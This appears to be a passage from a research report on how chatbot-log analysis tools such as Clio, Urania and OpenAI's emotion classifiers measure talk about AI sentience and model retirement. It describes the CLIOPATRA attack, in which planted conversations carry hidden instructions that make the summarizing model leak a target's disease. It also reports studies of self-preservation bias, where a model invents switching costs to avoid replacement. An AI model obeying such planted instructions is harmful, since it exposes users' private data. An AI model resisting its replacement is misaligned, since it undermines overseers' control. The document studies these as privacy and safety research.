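
Ramnath and colleagues measured omission more directly. They took 200 conversations between people and an AI assistant and asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to summarize each in a paragraph with all the necessary details. Two annotators compared every summary with its conversation. After the researchers removed eight poor-quality examples, 29.7% of the remaining summaries omitted at least one whole turn, not counting greetings. 73.4% omitted some detail, but that standard is extremely harsh, as the researchers acknowledge, because summaries are meant to leave out details.

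The summaries most often left out turns from the middle of the conversation, so a remark about retirement at the end may be somewhat more likely to be included. But these conversations had only 4 to 20 turns, and the summaries had 2 to 9 sentences. A two-sentence summary of a forty-turn conversation has to omit far more. Some of the summaries also attributed words to the wrong speaker, which could make it look as if the user raised a theme that the model raised.

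Automated checks are not yet good at finding omissions. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that missing information leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. Its method changes one fact in the source, keeps the summary fixed and measures how much the summary's probability under a language model falls. In the invented conversation, one could change Claude's retirement next month to an upgrade. If the summary stayed just as likely, it probably didn't depend on the retirement.

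On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this method scored between 0.764 and 0.825, compared with 0.640 for the best alternative that used only the text. The scores fell to between 0.591 and 0.624 once Karkehabadi and colleagues adjusted for rewording that didn't change the meaning. That is not much better than guessing, so for now somebody has to compare the summary with the conversation.

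### Removing names

Most tests of name removal count the names that a model misses, because those are the privacy failures. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) tested Clio's summary prompt with Claude models. They used unusual real names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as a place or mineral. On average, 3.9% of the summaries contained the name. When the user's message included an instruction to keep the name intact, the figure rose to 18.2%. For common first names, it was about 7.6% with or without the instruction, mostly because names like Austin and Virginia are also places.

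That instruction could matter for the rescue theme, because people trying to preserve a chatbot presumably give it many instructions, such as "remember your name" or "copy this word for word into your next version". If the summarizing model followed some of them, these conversations would leak more private detail than others.

Names are harder to hide in real documents than in two-sentence test cases. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) examined tools for hiding names in criminal case files before prosecutors decide on charges. It reports that OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of cases, and that GABRIEL, another OpenAI tool, missed at least one in 22.8% when running on GPT-5.4. A case file can contain many names, and a single miss counts as a failure, so the error rate per name is presumably much lower.

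The opposite error, removing harmless words, matters more for measuring a theme. *PRvL* (2025) describes models removing such words merely because they are capitalized or rare. In the weaker models, more than 29% of the removals were wrong. The larger models that Pham and colleagues tested mistook something else for a person's name at rates of about 0.2% or less. But when the researchers used Reddit usernames that resemble ordinary phrases, 39% of the names that Gemini 2.5 Flash reported were wrong. Newer models may have fixed much of this, since Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash found 92% to 93% of the unusual human names with no false alarms.

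Talk about AI models seems likely to produce such errors. "Claude" is also a person's name, many other model names are strings of letters and digits, and some users give their chatbot a name themselves. Suppose a user who calls GPT-4o "Juniper" asks for help with a petition to "save Juniper". A summarizing model that has to leave out names might write "a petition to save a friend", and the conversation could end up in a cluster about medical fundraising.

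Better models may reduce this problem but not eliminate it, because deleting identifying details also deletes context. *RedacBench* (2026) found that even leading models struggle to remove everything sensitive while keeping a text useful. In a small test for *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a judging model rated answers to the original prompts higher than answers to redacted ones about 75% to 80% of the time. None of these tests measured how often removing names hides which AI model people were discussing.

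### When Claude summarizes talk about Claude

Clio uses one Claude model to summarize another Claude model's conversations, with a prompt that names Claude as the speaker. If the summarizing model treats Claude's statements about itself differently from other statements, the summaries will be biased.

The model could show such a bias without writing anything false. *Value leakage* points out that when many numerical estimates are defensible, a model's values can shift which one it gives without the model stating anything it thinks is untrue. A two-sentence summary leaves at least as much room for this, because the model chooses which true things to mention.

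Researchers have mostly studied whether models give their own work higher marks, and the results conflict. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model it tested on medical answers ranked its own answer more favourably than the other judges ranked it. Showing or hiding the models' names changed only about 8% of the bias. But a model may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't judge the question. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this and found that only 51% of the earlier examples remained statistically significant.

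In the experiment closest to Clio's situation, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored one another's choices. The models wrote no prose, so the judges had no writing style to recognize. Without labels, the models' preference for their own choices disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. When the researchers added labels, choices marked "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 out of 7 and choices marked as another language model's work averaged about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. Naming Claude in Clio's prompt could work as a similar label.

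The effect seems to vary between Claude models. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured transcripts when told that Claude had written them. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This complicates log analysis because developers tend to use small, cheap models to read millions of conversations. The Stanford researchers who worked with Anthropic, for example, developed their questions with Haiku 4.5.

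The model that reads the logs may be a different version from the one that wrote the replies, so a preference for models in the same family matters too. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs of such a preference among judges built on the Qwen models, in nine of twelve pairings. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cautions that such differences can reflect both bias and real differences in quality. In *The Quiet Bundling*, however, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI did not rate their own company's code more favourably.

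All these studies concern scores, so they are only indirect evidence about summaries. A model that rates Claude's words highly might omit an embarrassing remark about retirement, or it might treat the remark as profound and put it first. The second is plausible. When Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 transcripts of two copies of itself talking, the model consistently claimed wonder and amazement and treated the exchanges as possibly joyful.

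Models may treat retirement differently from other topics. *Model Welfare*, another summary of Anthropic's testing, reports that seven Claude models rated their feelings about 18 aspects of their situation. Deprecation and the lack of a say over their successors scored lowest. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether such attitudes affect decisions. A model sees performance figures for a deployed system and a better candidate to replace it, and has to decide what to do. It does this twice with the same figures, once in the role of the deployed system and once as the candidate. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), a model shows bias in this test if it invents switching costs when it would be replaced but dismisses equivalent costs when it is the candidate. A model has much less at stake when summarizing someone else's conversation,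 so any effect on summaries may be smaller.

When Anthropic validated Clio, it found lower accuracy on harmful topics and blamed this partly on Claude's evasiveness. If that is right, a model's reluctance about a subject can distort a measurement of it. But the summaries of real conversations that safety tools had flagged were, if anything, more accurate than those of random conversations, so the evasiveness may have affected the synthetic conversations more than the summaries. And reluctance to discuss drug manufacturing doesn't imply reluctance to report that Claude talked about its retirement.

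### Checking for this bias

A defender of Clio could fairly reply that developers can test for all of this. Among the conversations that users have agreed to share, people can find some that mention retirement and compare them with their summaries.

Planted conversations would give a cleaner test, because a researcher can change one thing at a time. The researcher could write 100 conversations in which the chatbot mentions a coming retirement, and make three versions of each, with Claude retiring in one, a rival's chatbot in another and an accounting program in the third. If the summaries mentioned the accounting program's retirement 90 times and Claude's only 60 times, that would be strong evidence of bias. The researcher should ask the summarizing model specifically about retirement, because summaries based on the default question might omit it equally often in all three versions.

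A second developer's model could also summarize the same conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a similar check, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 was used to recheck Claude's grading on 250 prompts. The two graders differed most on Llama 4's answers, and a manual investigation found that they had measured even-handedness differently. So a disagreement between models shows researchers what to check, but a person still has to decide which model is right. Using planted conversations for the comparison would avoid sending users' private logs to a competitor.

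Agreement between two Claude models would be less reassuring, because they may share the same assumptions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes this criticism of Anthropic's alignment tests, where the evaluators come largely from the same model family. The summarizing model's own answer about whether it was biased would be even weaker evidence. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model often notes that it cannot introspect reliably.

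Nobody appears to have published any of these checks for summaries of talk about AI sentience, retirement or rescue. For example, Anthropic gave no error rate for its clusters of Claude's apparent distress. The checks would be affordable. At 2024 prices, summarizing the 300 planted conversations would cost about 14 cents, or perhaps a dollar or two if they were as long as the database conversation. Most of the expense would be paying people to write the conversations and read the results.

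## Group sizes, privacy noise and rare themes

Clio discards small clusters, which protects users but makes rare themes hard to measure. Talk of a model's retirement, for example, could disappear before analysts saw any results, even if every summary recorded it accurately.

### Minimum group sizes

Clio keeps a cluster only if it contains enough conversations and enough different accounts. These two minimums are its *aggregation thresholds*. A minimum number of conversations would not protect privacy well by itself, because one person can easily hold 50 conversations about the same thing. Anthropic says publicly that each insight must represent "a meaningful diversity of users", but it has published neither minimum. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's general study of ChatGPT use included only results that combined data from 100 users.

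The thresholds resemble *k-anonymity*, a rule that the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney described in 2002. A table satisfies the rule if every row matches at least k − 1 others on the details an outsider could use to identify someone, such as age, sex and postcode. If k is 25, an outsider who knows all three details about a neighbour can narrow the search to no fewer than 25 rows.

Clio doesn't formally satisfy this rule, because it releases written descriptions, which have no fixed list of identifying details. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that rich text makes formal guarantees difficult. The rule also has a well-known weakness. If all 25 matching rows list the same illness, the outsider learns the neighbour's illness without knowing which row is theirs. Clio's clusters have the same weakness because they group conversations by topic, so anyone who can tell that a person belongs to a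 cluster also knows roughly what that person talked about.

Clio also hides any overlap between clusters that contains too few users, but readers can sometimes work out the missing number by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, so the last one must show high frustration. The same would happen if Anthropic reported that users raised the deprecation theme in 97 of 100 conversations and hid the number in which Claude raised it. Anthropic considers this a privacy harm only if the recovered number reveals something about an identifiable person, group or organization.

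These limits apply to research. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the thresholds and the privacy audit so that authorized staff can trace a cluster to particular accounts. A theme too small for a published study can therefore still be visible to some people inside the company.

### A theme in 100 of a million conversations

Suppose the deprecation theme occurs in 100 of one million conversations (0.01%), the average cluster holds about 100 conversations, and Clio requires each cluster to have at least 50 conversations from at least 25 accounts. (Both thresholds are invented.) Whether the theme appears in the results depends on how many accounts the 100 conversations came from and how Clio clusters them.

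| Where the 100 conversations land | Who wrote them | What Clio does | What analysts see |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one cluster | 80 users | Keeps it | A name like "Discuss the retirement of AI models", with a size of 100 |
| Five in each of 20 clusters | 80 users | Keeps all 20 | Twenty names about philosophy, software or emotional support |
| All in one cluster | Three users | Discards it | Nothing about retirement |

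If the conversations form one cluster, analysts can divide 100 by a million and get the right answer.

If they scatter, the theme makes up only 5% of each of the 20 clusters, almost certainly too little to affect their names.

If three heavy users wrote all the conversations, the cluster meets the minimum number of conversations but not the minimum number of accounts. The account minimum is meant to exclude such clusters, because friends of those three people might recognize them from a description of what they discussed. Since 2026, Clio may instead merge the cluster with other small ones, and the merged description might not mention retirement. The theme appears in as many conversations as in the other two cases, but far fewer users raise it.

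A theme can also disappear even when many people discuss it. Anthropic warns that differences in how Claude describes a behaviour can split one topic across several clusters. If 100 conversations from 80 users split into three clusters of about 33, all three would fall below the minimum of 50. Clio applies its thresholds after clustering, so small differences in the wording of the summaries can determine whether a theme is kept.

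An analyst who finds no cluster about AI model retirement can't tell whether people rarely discuss it or whether Clio scattered, split or discarded the conversations. Anthropic says Clio cannot conclusively prove that a pattern is absent and is not useful for identifying rare behaviour. Outsiders can't calculate how common a theme must be for Clio to show it, because Anthropic withholds the thresholds and the number of clusters.

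The planned increase in the minimum number of users will make this worse. If the minimum rose to 500, the theme would disappear in all three rows of the table. To have any chance of getting its own cluster, a theme would need to occur in at least 0.05% of conversations in a sample of a million, or at least 0.2% in the samples of about 250,000 that Anthropic used for the outside research groups.

### What differential privacy promises

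Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise to results, so that the results reveal very little about whether any one record was in the data. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition. A procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(x)\in E]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in E]+\delta$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two sets of conversations that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. $E$ is any set of possible results, such as "the published count is above 100". The inequality must hold for every $E$ and every such pair, whichever set contains the extra conversation.

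Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any result. If delta is zero and epsilon is 0.1, adding a conversation can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. That limit rises to about 2.7 times at an epsilon of 1 and about 148 times at an epsilon of 5. A smaller epsilon therefore gives more privacy.

Delta ($\delta$) is a small probability by which the procedure may exceed that limit. It has to be tiny because a procedure that printed each conversation in full with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would satisfy the definition with a delta of 0.00001, even with epsilon at zero. Applied to a million conversations, it would print about ten.

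Unlike k-anonymity, this guarantee holds no matter what an attacker already knows. It also holds no matter what anyone later does with the results. But epsilons add up across releases from the same data, so two results with an epsilon of 1 each have a combined epsilon of 2.

### Urania

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Google, built Urania to find out whether a system like Clio could offer this guarantee and still be useful. It works in five steps:

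1. A language model summarizes each conversation, and Urania embeds the summary with the same model as Clio.
2. A version of k-means with added noise chooses the cluster centres. Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never releases the assignments.
3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold.
4. A language model reads the summaries of some conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each, from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords.
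5. A language model writes a description of the cluster from those keywords alone.

The model in the last step is never given a conversation or a summary, so it has nothing private to repeat. Clio relies on its models to follow instructions about privacy, but Urania's guarantee would hold even if its models did not follow them. However, the noise can let an empty cluster pass the size test by chance, in which case Urania gives it random keywords and publishes a description based on no conversations.

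The keyword list could reveal something about the private chats, so Urania either adds separate noise when building it, with an epsilon of 1, or takes it from public chats. The total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons for the keyword list, the group centres, the group sizes and the keyword counts.

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on the public LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations and compared its descriptions with those from a simplified copy of Clio. They measured how many of the copy's topics also appeared in Urania's descriptions.

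| Setting, as Liu and colleagues name it | Total epsilon | Share of topics kept |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | Unlimited | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 5 | 0.078 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high one. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the noisy k-means, which placed many centres far from any actual conversations. Between the very low and low settings, the number of clusters fell by only 11%, but the share of topics kept fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically drops some kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. Rare topics are the most likely candidates, because a few dozen conversations have little influence on the position of a noisy centre.

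The names of the settings also overstate how much privacy they guarantee. The "high privacy" setting still allows one conversation to make a result up to 148 times as likely, and at an epsilon of 17 the limit is about 24 million times, which is almost no guarantee. These are worst-case limits, and actual leakage may be much lower.

Other measures of quality barely changed. The average similarity in meaning between Urania's descriptions and those from the copy of Clio stayed at about 0.75, and a language model that compared the two sets chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. But in separate ratings, both sets averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. The model may simply have favored broad descriptions. For example, when a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the copy of Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications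 and Open Source Technology".

A question about a chatbot's retirement would probably end up somewhere similar. If none of the 200 keywords concerned retirement, the theme would be missing from the descriptions even if no noise were added. An analyst could add "AI model retirement" to the list by hand, which wouldn't reduce privacy because the addition wouldn't depend on anyone's data. But the noisy clustering would still have to group enough of those conversations together.

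Urania also protects individual conversations rather than whole users. For someone with 20 conversations in the data, the privacy guarantee is weaker, with an epsilon 20 times as large. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users as an open problem.

### The noise in a single count

Much of what Urania loses comes from having to discover and describe the topics. A developer who only wants to count conversations about deprecation can skip both steps. It can run a classifier on every conversation, count the positive results and add noise once, to the total.

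The usual choice is *Laplace noise*, a random number that is most often close to zero and becomes exponentially less likely further away. If adding or removing one user can change the count by at most $\Delta$, the noise needs a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2}\,\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

With one conversation per user, $\Delta$ is 1. At an epsilon of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 and stays within 3 of zero 95% of the time, so a true count of 100 would usually appear as 97 to 103. Sampling adds much more uncertainty, since a count of about 100 varies between random samples with a standard deviation of roughly 10. The classifier's mistakes would probably also matter more than the privacy noise.

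With up to 20 conversations per user, one person can change the count by 20, so the standard deviation of the noise rises to about 28. The noise then changes the count by no more than 60 in 95% of cases, so a true count of 100 could appear as low as 40 or as high as 160. For a theme in 2,000 conversations, the same range would mean an error of at most about 3%.

The developer also has to enforce the limit of 20 conversations per user by ignoring any beyond that. If three people wrote all 100 conversations about retirement, at most 60 would count.

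Counting users avoids most of this. Each person adds at most one to the total however much they write, so the standard deviation returns to 1.4. The three heavy users would then appear as a count near 3, probably between 0 and 6. Readers could tell from this that the theme is very rare among users, but they couldn't be sure that anyone had raised it at all.

Publishing more numbers requires more noise. Suppose a developer wants user counts for all three themes, each split by whether the user or the model raised it first. To keep the total epsilon at 1 across six counts, it could give each an epsilon of one sixth, which raises the standard deviation to about 8.5. That would still be accurate enough to distinguish 100 users from 50. A further split by country and month would spread a group of 100 users across hundreds of cells, and the noise would be larger than nearly all of the counts.

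A developer can therefore protect privacy and still publish how many users or conversations touched on a theme, even one that occurs in only 1 in 10,000 conversations. Privacy does limit the release of quotations, written descriptions of small clusters and detailed breakdowns, and it makes it hard to discover a rare theme that nobody thought to count. If a developer could run the classifier but publishes no total, privacy is a weak explanation. It is more likely that nobody asked the question, or that the developer didn't trust the classifier or preferred not to publish the answer.

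### How cluster descriptions leak

Written descriptions are riskier than counts because they can carry details from a single conversation. How much they reveal depends on how the system writes them and on whether an attacker can add conversations to the data.

Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who only reads the descriptions. Each of the 200 runs used about 100 synthetic conversations and included a sensitive medical one half the time. They then tried to tell whether that conversation had been included by how closely any description resembled it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detection scored 0.58 against the copy of Clio and 0.53 against Urania. With only 200 runs, that difference could easily be chance. The test is therefore weak evidence that Urania is safer, but it suggests that this simple attack doesn't work well on either system.

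Descriptions that quote users are much less safe. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, then clustered the conversations. When the cluster descriptions quoted example conversations, they revealed at least one planted string for 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any (96.2%). But only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings leaked, because each description quoted very little.

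Mehta then removed every cluster with fewer than 25 conversations and used pattern matching to delete anything that looked like an identifier. No planted strings leaked. But Mehta didn't test the two defences separately, and the deletion rules included patterns for the planted strings. All 32 clusters that passed the size limit still contained planted strings, so the deletion probably prevented most of the leaks. A real conversation could identify someone through details that no pattern would catch, such as a description of an unusual job.

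The size limit also removed many rare topics. It cut 22 of the 54 clusters, but those 22 contained only about 7% of the planted strings and so presumably about 7% of the conversations. A table of common topics would have looked almost the same afterwards. The limit applied to conversations, not users, so one talkative person could have filled a cluster of 25.

Clio writes new sentences instead of quoting users, so the 96% figure doesn't apply to it. *CLIOPATRA*, an attack by Annamalai and colleagues, is more relevant. It assumes the attacker knows a person's age, gender and at least one symptom, and wants to learn which disease that person discussed with a chatbot. The attacker can create accounts, add conversations to the data and read the published cluster descriptions.

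The attacker writes conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio will probably group them together. The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions meant to make Clio's models include the disease in the cluster's description. If Clio requires 50 conversations per cluster, the attacker plants 49, so the cluster reaches the minimum only if the target's conversation joins it. The threshold is supposed to hide each person among 49 others, but in this cluster the attacker wrote the other 49 conversations.

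Annamalai and colleagues tested this on a local copy of Clio with 1,000 public chats and 100 synthetic medical conversations. When the copy used Claude models, an attacker who knew one symptom named the right disease for 39% of the targets, compared with 22% when guessing from the same facts without Clio's output. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a description clearly matched, named a disease for 17% of the targets and was right every time. The abstract's figure of "up to 65%" comes from the same cautious attack when Clio used Qwen models, which Anthropic didn't design its prompts for.

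The attack works less well on larger datasets because the planted conversations are less likely to land in the same cluster as the target's. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious attack succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The 2% represents just two conversations, so the true rate is very uncertain. Nobody has published a test on millions of chats.

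Across all the models, Clio's automated privacy auditor accepted all 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease, and gave more than half of them a perfect score. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender are common information. These scores roughly follow its scoring scale, which measures whether a description identifies someone and doesn't account for what a particular reader already knows.

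Urania did better, even at epsilons of 25 and 50, which are very weak privacy settings. Against Claude models, the share of the cautious attacker's answers that were correct fell from 100% to 65% at an epsilon of 50 and 48% at 25. With Qwen models, it stayed at 100% at an epsilon of 50. The noise helps because it sometimes puts an unrelated disease into a description, so neither an attacker nor an honest researcher can fully trust the description.

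### Whether the attack is practical

Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It doesn't announce the period a study covers until afterwards, draws a random sample from a very large amount of traffic, and has people review the descriptions before release. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn about a study in advance, and that abusers already add large numbers of automated conversations to Claude's traffic. Attackers can also now read the results easily, because Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) announced the public release of aggregate data from all three outside projects.

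Anthropic has the better argument about attacks on one chosen person. Suppose the study draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million (the second number is invented), so each has a 1 in 400 chance of selection. The attacker would have to plant about 20,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, which an automated operation might manage. But the target's own conversation also has only a 1 in 400 chance of selection, and the attacker can't raise that chance by planting conversations.

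The attack still shows that a minimum group size doesn't guarantee privacy. Raising the minimum from 50 to 500 would make the attacker plant ten times as many conversations, but Clio still couldn't distinguish 499 strangers from one person with 499 accounts.

Someone could also plant conversations to make a topic look more common than it is. Anthropic mentions this possibility but considers it impractical for the same reasons. That is plausible for common topics but much less so for rare ones. If a theme occurs in 0.01% of 100 million conversations, 10,000 extra conversations would double its count. Wu's collection of #keep4o posts on X came from 6,270 accounts. If each of those people had held two conversations with a chatbot about saving it, that would have been more than enough to double such a count. They wouldn't need hidden instructions, or knowledge of the sampling period if they kept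 the campaign going. Thresholds and privacy noise wouldn't prevent this, because the accounts and conversations would be real.

### The case for coarser releases

The attacks on descriptions depend on free text. A fixed label such as "deprecation theme: yes" can't reveal a disease or an email address, even if someone hides instructions in a conversation. For especially sensitive subjects, Mehta recommends that organizations consider publishing statistics without cluster descriptions.

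Fixed labels still leave some risks. Annamalai and colleagues point out that some of OpenAI's classifiers for its general study have up to 333 possible labels, and a rare combination of labels could single out a conversation. They also outline, but haven't tested, an attack in which someone creates accounts to fill up a group of 100 users. This attack would be harder with a handful of broad labels than with hundreds of narrow ones.

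Coarser releases leave out detail. A total for the deprecation theme wouldn't show that some users were planning funerals while others wanted a retirement date for their software. It would also miss anything nobody thought to ask about.

The loss seems small, though, for measuring how common these themes are. Most of the important distinctions are easy to define in advance: whether the user or the model spoke first, whether the talk was fiction, and whether the user was a software developer checking a date. A chatbot developer could study open-ended clusters internally, use them to choose five or six labels, and publish only the noisy totals. Descriptions of large clusters could still be worth publishing, because they are less likely to include any one person's details.

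### Communities without names

A description can also expose a small community without identifying any individual. Anthropic acknowledged this risk to *group privacy* in 2024, though it considered such violations unlikely. Under its 2026 rules, it is a harm if readers learn something sensitive about the members of one recognizable local religious congregation. But Anthropic doesn't consider it harmful for readers to learn that some Claude users are job hunting, because that describes millions of people.

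Suppose 60 people on an online forum share a file of "memories" that they paste into Claude to recreate a retired model's personality. They post about the project under their real names. Clio groups their conversations into a cluster of 60 accounts, which passes a threshold of 25. According to the published description, users restored a retired AI companion from a shared file, and many said they no longer saw their friends.

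The description names nobody and would probably pass the privacy audit. But anyone who knows the forum can guess whom it describes, and each of the 60 members appears to have given up their friends, which may be false for some of them. Anthropic warns that cluster descriptions tend to emphasize the most concerning conversations, so a description can sound worse than the typical conversation.

The Imperial College London team also used distinctive phrases in a real cluster's description to link the cluster to an open-source project. Anthropic didn't treat this as a violation, since the project has many unrelated users and the link exposed none of them. A shared memory file could leave equally distinctive phrases in a description, but its users would all belong to one forum.

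Differential privacy wouldn't solve this problem. It limits how much the result depends on any one person's data, but removing one of the forum's 60 members would hardly change what the cluster reveals about the other 59. Protecting the whole forum to the same degree would take about 60 times as much noise as protecting one member, enough to hide any theme that only a few hundred people discuss.

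A minimum of 100 accounts would protect the forum by removing the cluster, but the study would not show that such a group exists. Reporting a total for the rescue theme would be a reasonable compromise. If the theme is very rare, the 60 members might make up most of that total, but the total would reveal only that some users talk about saving a model, which the members already say in public.

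## How the OpenAI–MIT study flagged conversations

One classifier in OpenAI's study of affective use covered claims by the chatbot that it was sentient, so the study comes close to counting part of the sentience theme. But it counted these claims only in conversations that had already shown signs of emotional need.

### Whose conversations the study covered

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report roughly 36 million automated classifications of over 3 million conversations. The nearly 40 million "interactions" in OpenAI's announcement are probably the same classifications, described more loosely.

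The conversations all came from Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud in real time. The researchers expected voice to produce more emotional use than text. They ran the classifiers on transcripts and compared two groups of users, starting in the last quarter of 2024. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on any single day joined the heavy-user group and stayed in it for the rest of the study. The control group was a random sample of voice mode users.

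Neither group represents ChatGPT users in general. Many people never talk to ChatGPT aloud. In a separate trial from the same project, nearly 70% of participants had never used a voice mode before. The researchers also analyzed only English conversations and excluded users who reported being under 18.

The software linked its labels to internal user IDs, so the researchers could follow the same person for weeks and compare the labels with that person's survey answers. Clio's published clusters don't allow either. But the software kept no text, so nobody could check whether the chatbot in a flagged conversation had claimed to be conscious or had just said it was happy to help.

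### Five broad classifiers and twenty narrow ones

The researchers' classifier set, EmoClassifiersV1, has 25 classifiers in two tiers. The five top-level classifiers check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues or dependence on the chatbot. The other twenty are more specific. Twelve cover what the user says, six cover what the chatbot says, and two cover an exchange between them.

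Each narrow classifier is linked to one or more of the five broad, top-level classifiers and runs only if at least one of them returns "yes". Otherwise, the software skips the narrow classifier and records its answer as "no".

The gate saves computing time because most conversations have little emotional content. Running all 25 classifiers on 3 million conversations would take 75 million classifications, about twice as many as the researchers report. Some of the saving may have come from skipping conversations in other languages, and the published totals don't separate the two effects.

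Six of the narrow classifiers come closest to the themes of sentience, deprecation and rescue:

| Classifier | Whose words | What counts as "yes" | Limits for measuring the themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Chatbot | A claim that it has sentience | Covers claims only, not denials or open discussion |
| Attributing Human Qualities | User | Treating the chatbot as human-like | Includes remarks like "You always know how to make me feel better" |
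| Desire for Feelings | User | Wishing that the chatbot had feelings | Doesn't cover believing that it has them |
| Distress from Unavailability | User | Signs of dependency, such as anxiety during an outage | Mixes grief over a retired model with annoyance at delays |
| Expression of Desire | Chatbot | Wanting a specific outcome | Mixes a plea for rescue with "I want to help you with your problem" |
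| Demands | Chatbot | Neediness or clinginess | Doesn't record what the chatbot demanded |

No classifier in the set covers deprecation or rescue. If a chatbot begged a user to stop OpenAI from deleting it, the classifiers would probably record an expression of desire and perhaps a demand. That record would be indistinguishable from one for a chatbot that said it wanted the user to keep chatting.

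The set also has no classifier for users who ask whether ChatGPT is conscious or say that it is. Some of these users would count as attributing human qualities to it, but so would many people who were only being polite. The study therefore measured what the chatbot said about sentience better than what users said.

The study had no labels for deprecation or rescue, probably because GPT-4o was still ChatGPT's default model in late 2024, about nine months before the protests over its removal. Privacy doesn't explain the omission, since a label for model retirement would reveal no more than one for pet names.

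### What the prompts leave open

The prompt for the sentience classifier is the single question "Does the assistant's message claim that it has sentience?" It has no examples, whereas the prompt for Expression of Desire has five worked examples and several exclusions. A strict model might flag a message only when the chatbot calls itself sentient or conscious. A looser one might also flag "I feel close to you", which belongs to the sentience theme because it is a claim to have feelings.

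All the narrow classifiers share some general instructions. The model should ignore fiction that the user has asked for help with, so the novelist's robot wouldn't count. It can answer "no" if a message is too short to judge, and it should answer "no" if there is no emotional content. That last rule makes sense for pet names but is odd for sentience. A chatbot that says "I have some form of experience, though I can't prove it" is claiming sentience, but a model following the instructions could reasonably judge the message unemotional and answer "no".

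The model can also answer "unsure", and Phang and colleagues don't explain how they counted those answers. This probably matters little for most of the classifiers, but it could matter more for sentience, because chatbots often hedge when they talk about their own experience.

In the published prompts, the model classifies one marked message at a time, with the earlier messages included only as context. For the platform study, the researchers used a slightly different version that classified the whole conversation at once. A model checking a long transcript in one pass could miss a single remark near the end, much as Clio's summaries can. Classifying messages separately makes a false alarm more likely in a long conversation, because each message is another chance for one. Phang and colleagues tested a correction for this.

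### Conversations the gate would miss

The invented conversations below illustrate the gate's effect. Their results are predictions from the published definitions.

| Conversation | Gate | Likely record |
|---|---|---|
| A student and the chatbot calmly debate machine consciousness, and the chatbot concludes that it has experiences | Closed | Sentience: no |
| While helping with a recipe, the chatbot says it truly enjoys these evenings | Closed | Sentience: no |
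| A user calls the chatbot their only friend, and it replies that it is conscious and cares about them | Open | Sentience: yes |
| A user says they can't cope without GPT-4o and asks for help with a petition to save it | Open | Distress from Unavailability: yes |
| A software developer asks when a model will shut down | Closed | "No" to everything |
| A lonely novelist, after talking about being isolated, asks for a scene in which a robot says it is alive | Open | Sentience: no, because the claim is fiction |

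The student's conversation contains the most carefully thought-out claim of sentience in the table, but the sentience classifier would probably not run on it because the student shows no sign of loneliness, vulnerability, compulsive use, self-doubt or dependence.

Which conversations the sentience classifier runs on depends on which broad classifiers are linked to it. The paper's text doesn't list these links, but they can be checked in the code, released as OpenAI's *Classifiers for "Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being in ChatGPT"* (2025). Even if all five broad classifiers were linked to it, the sentience classifier wouldn't run on the student's conversation. With fewer links, it would run on fewer conversations. If it were linked only to the dependence classifier, for example, it wouldn't run on a conversation in which a user confided a painful secret but showed no reliance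 on the chatbot.

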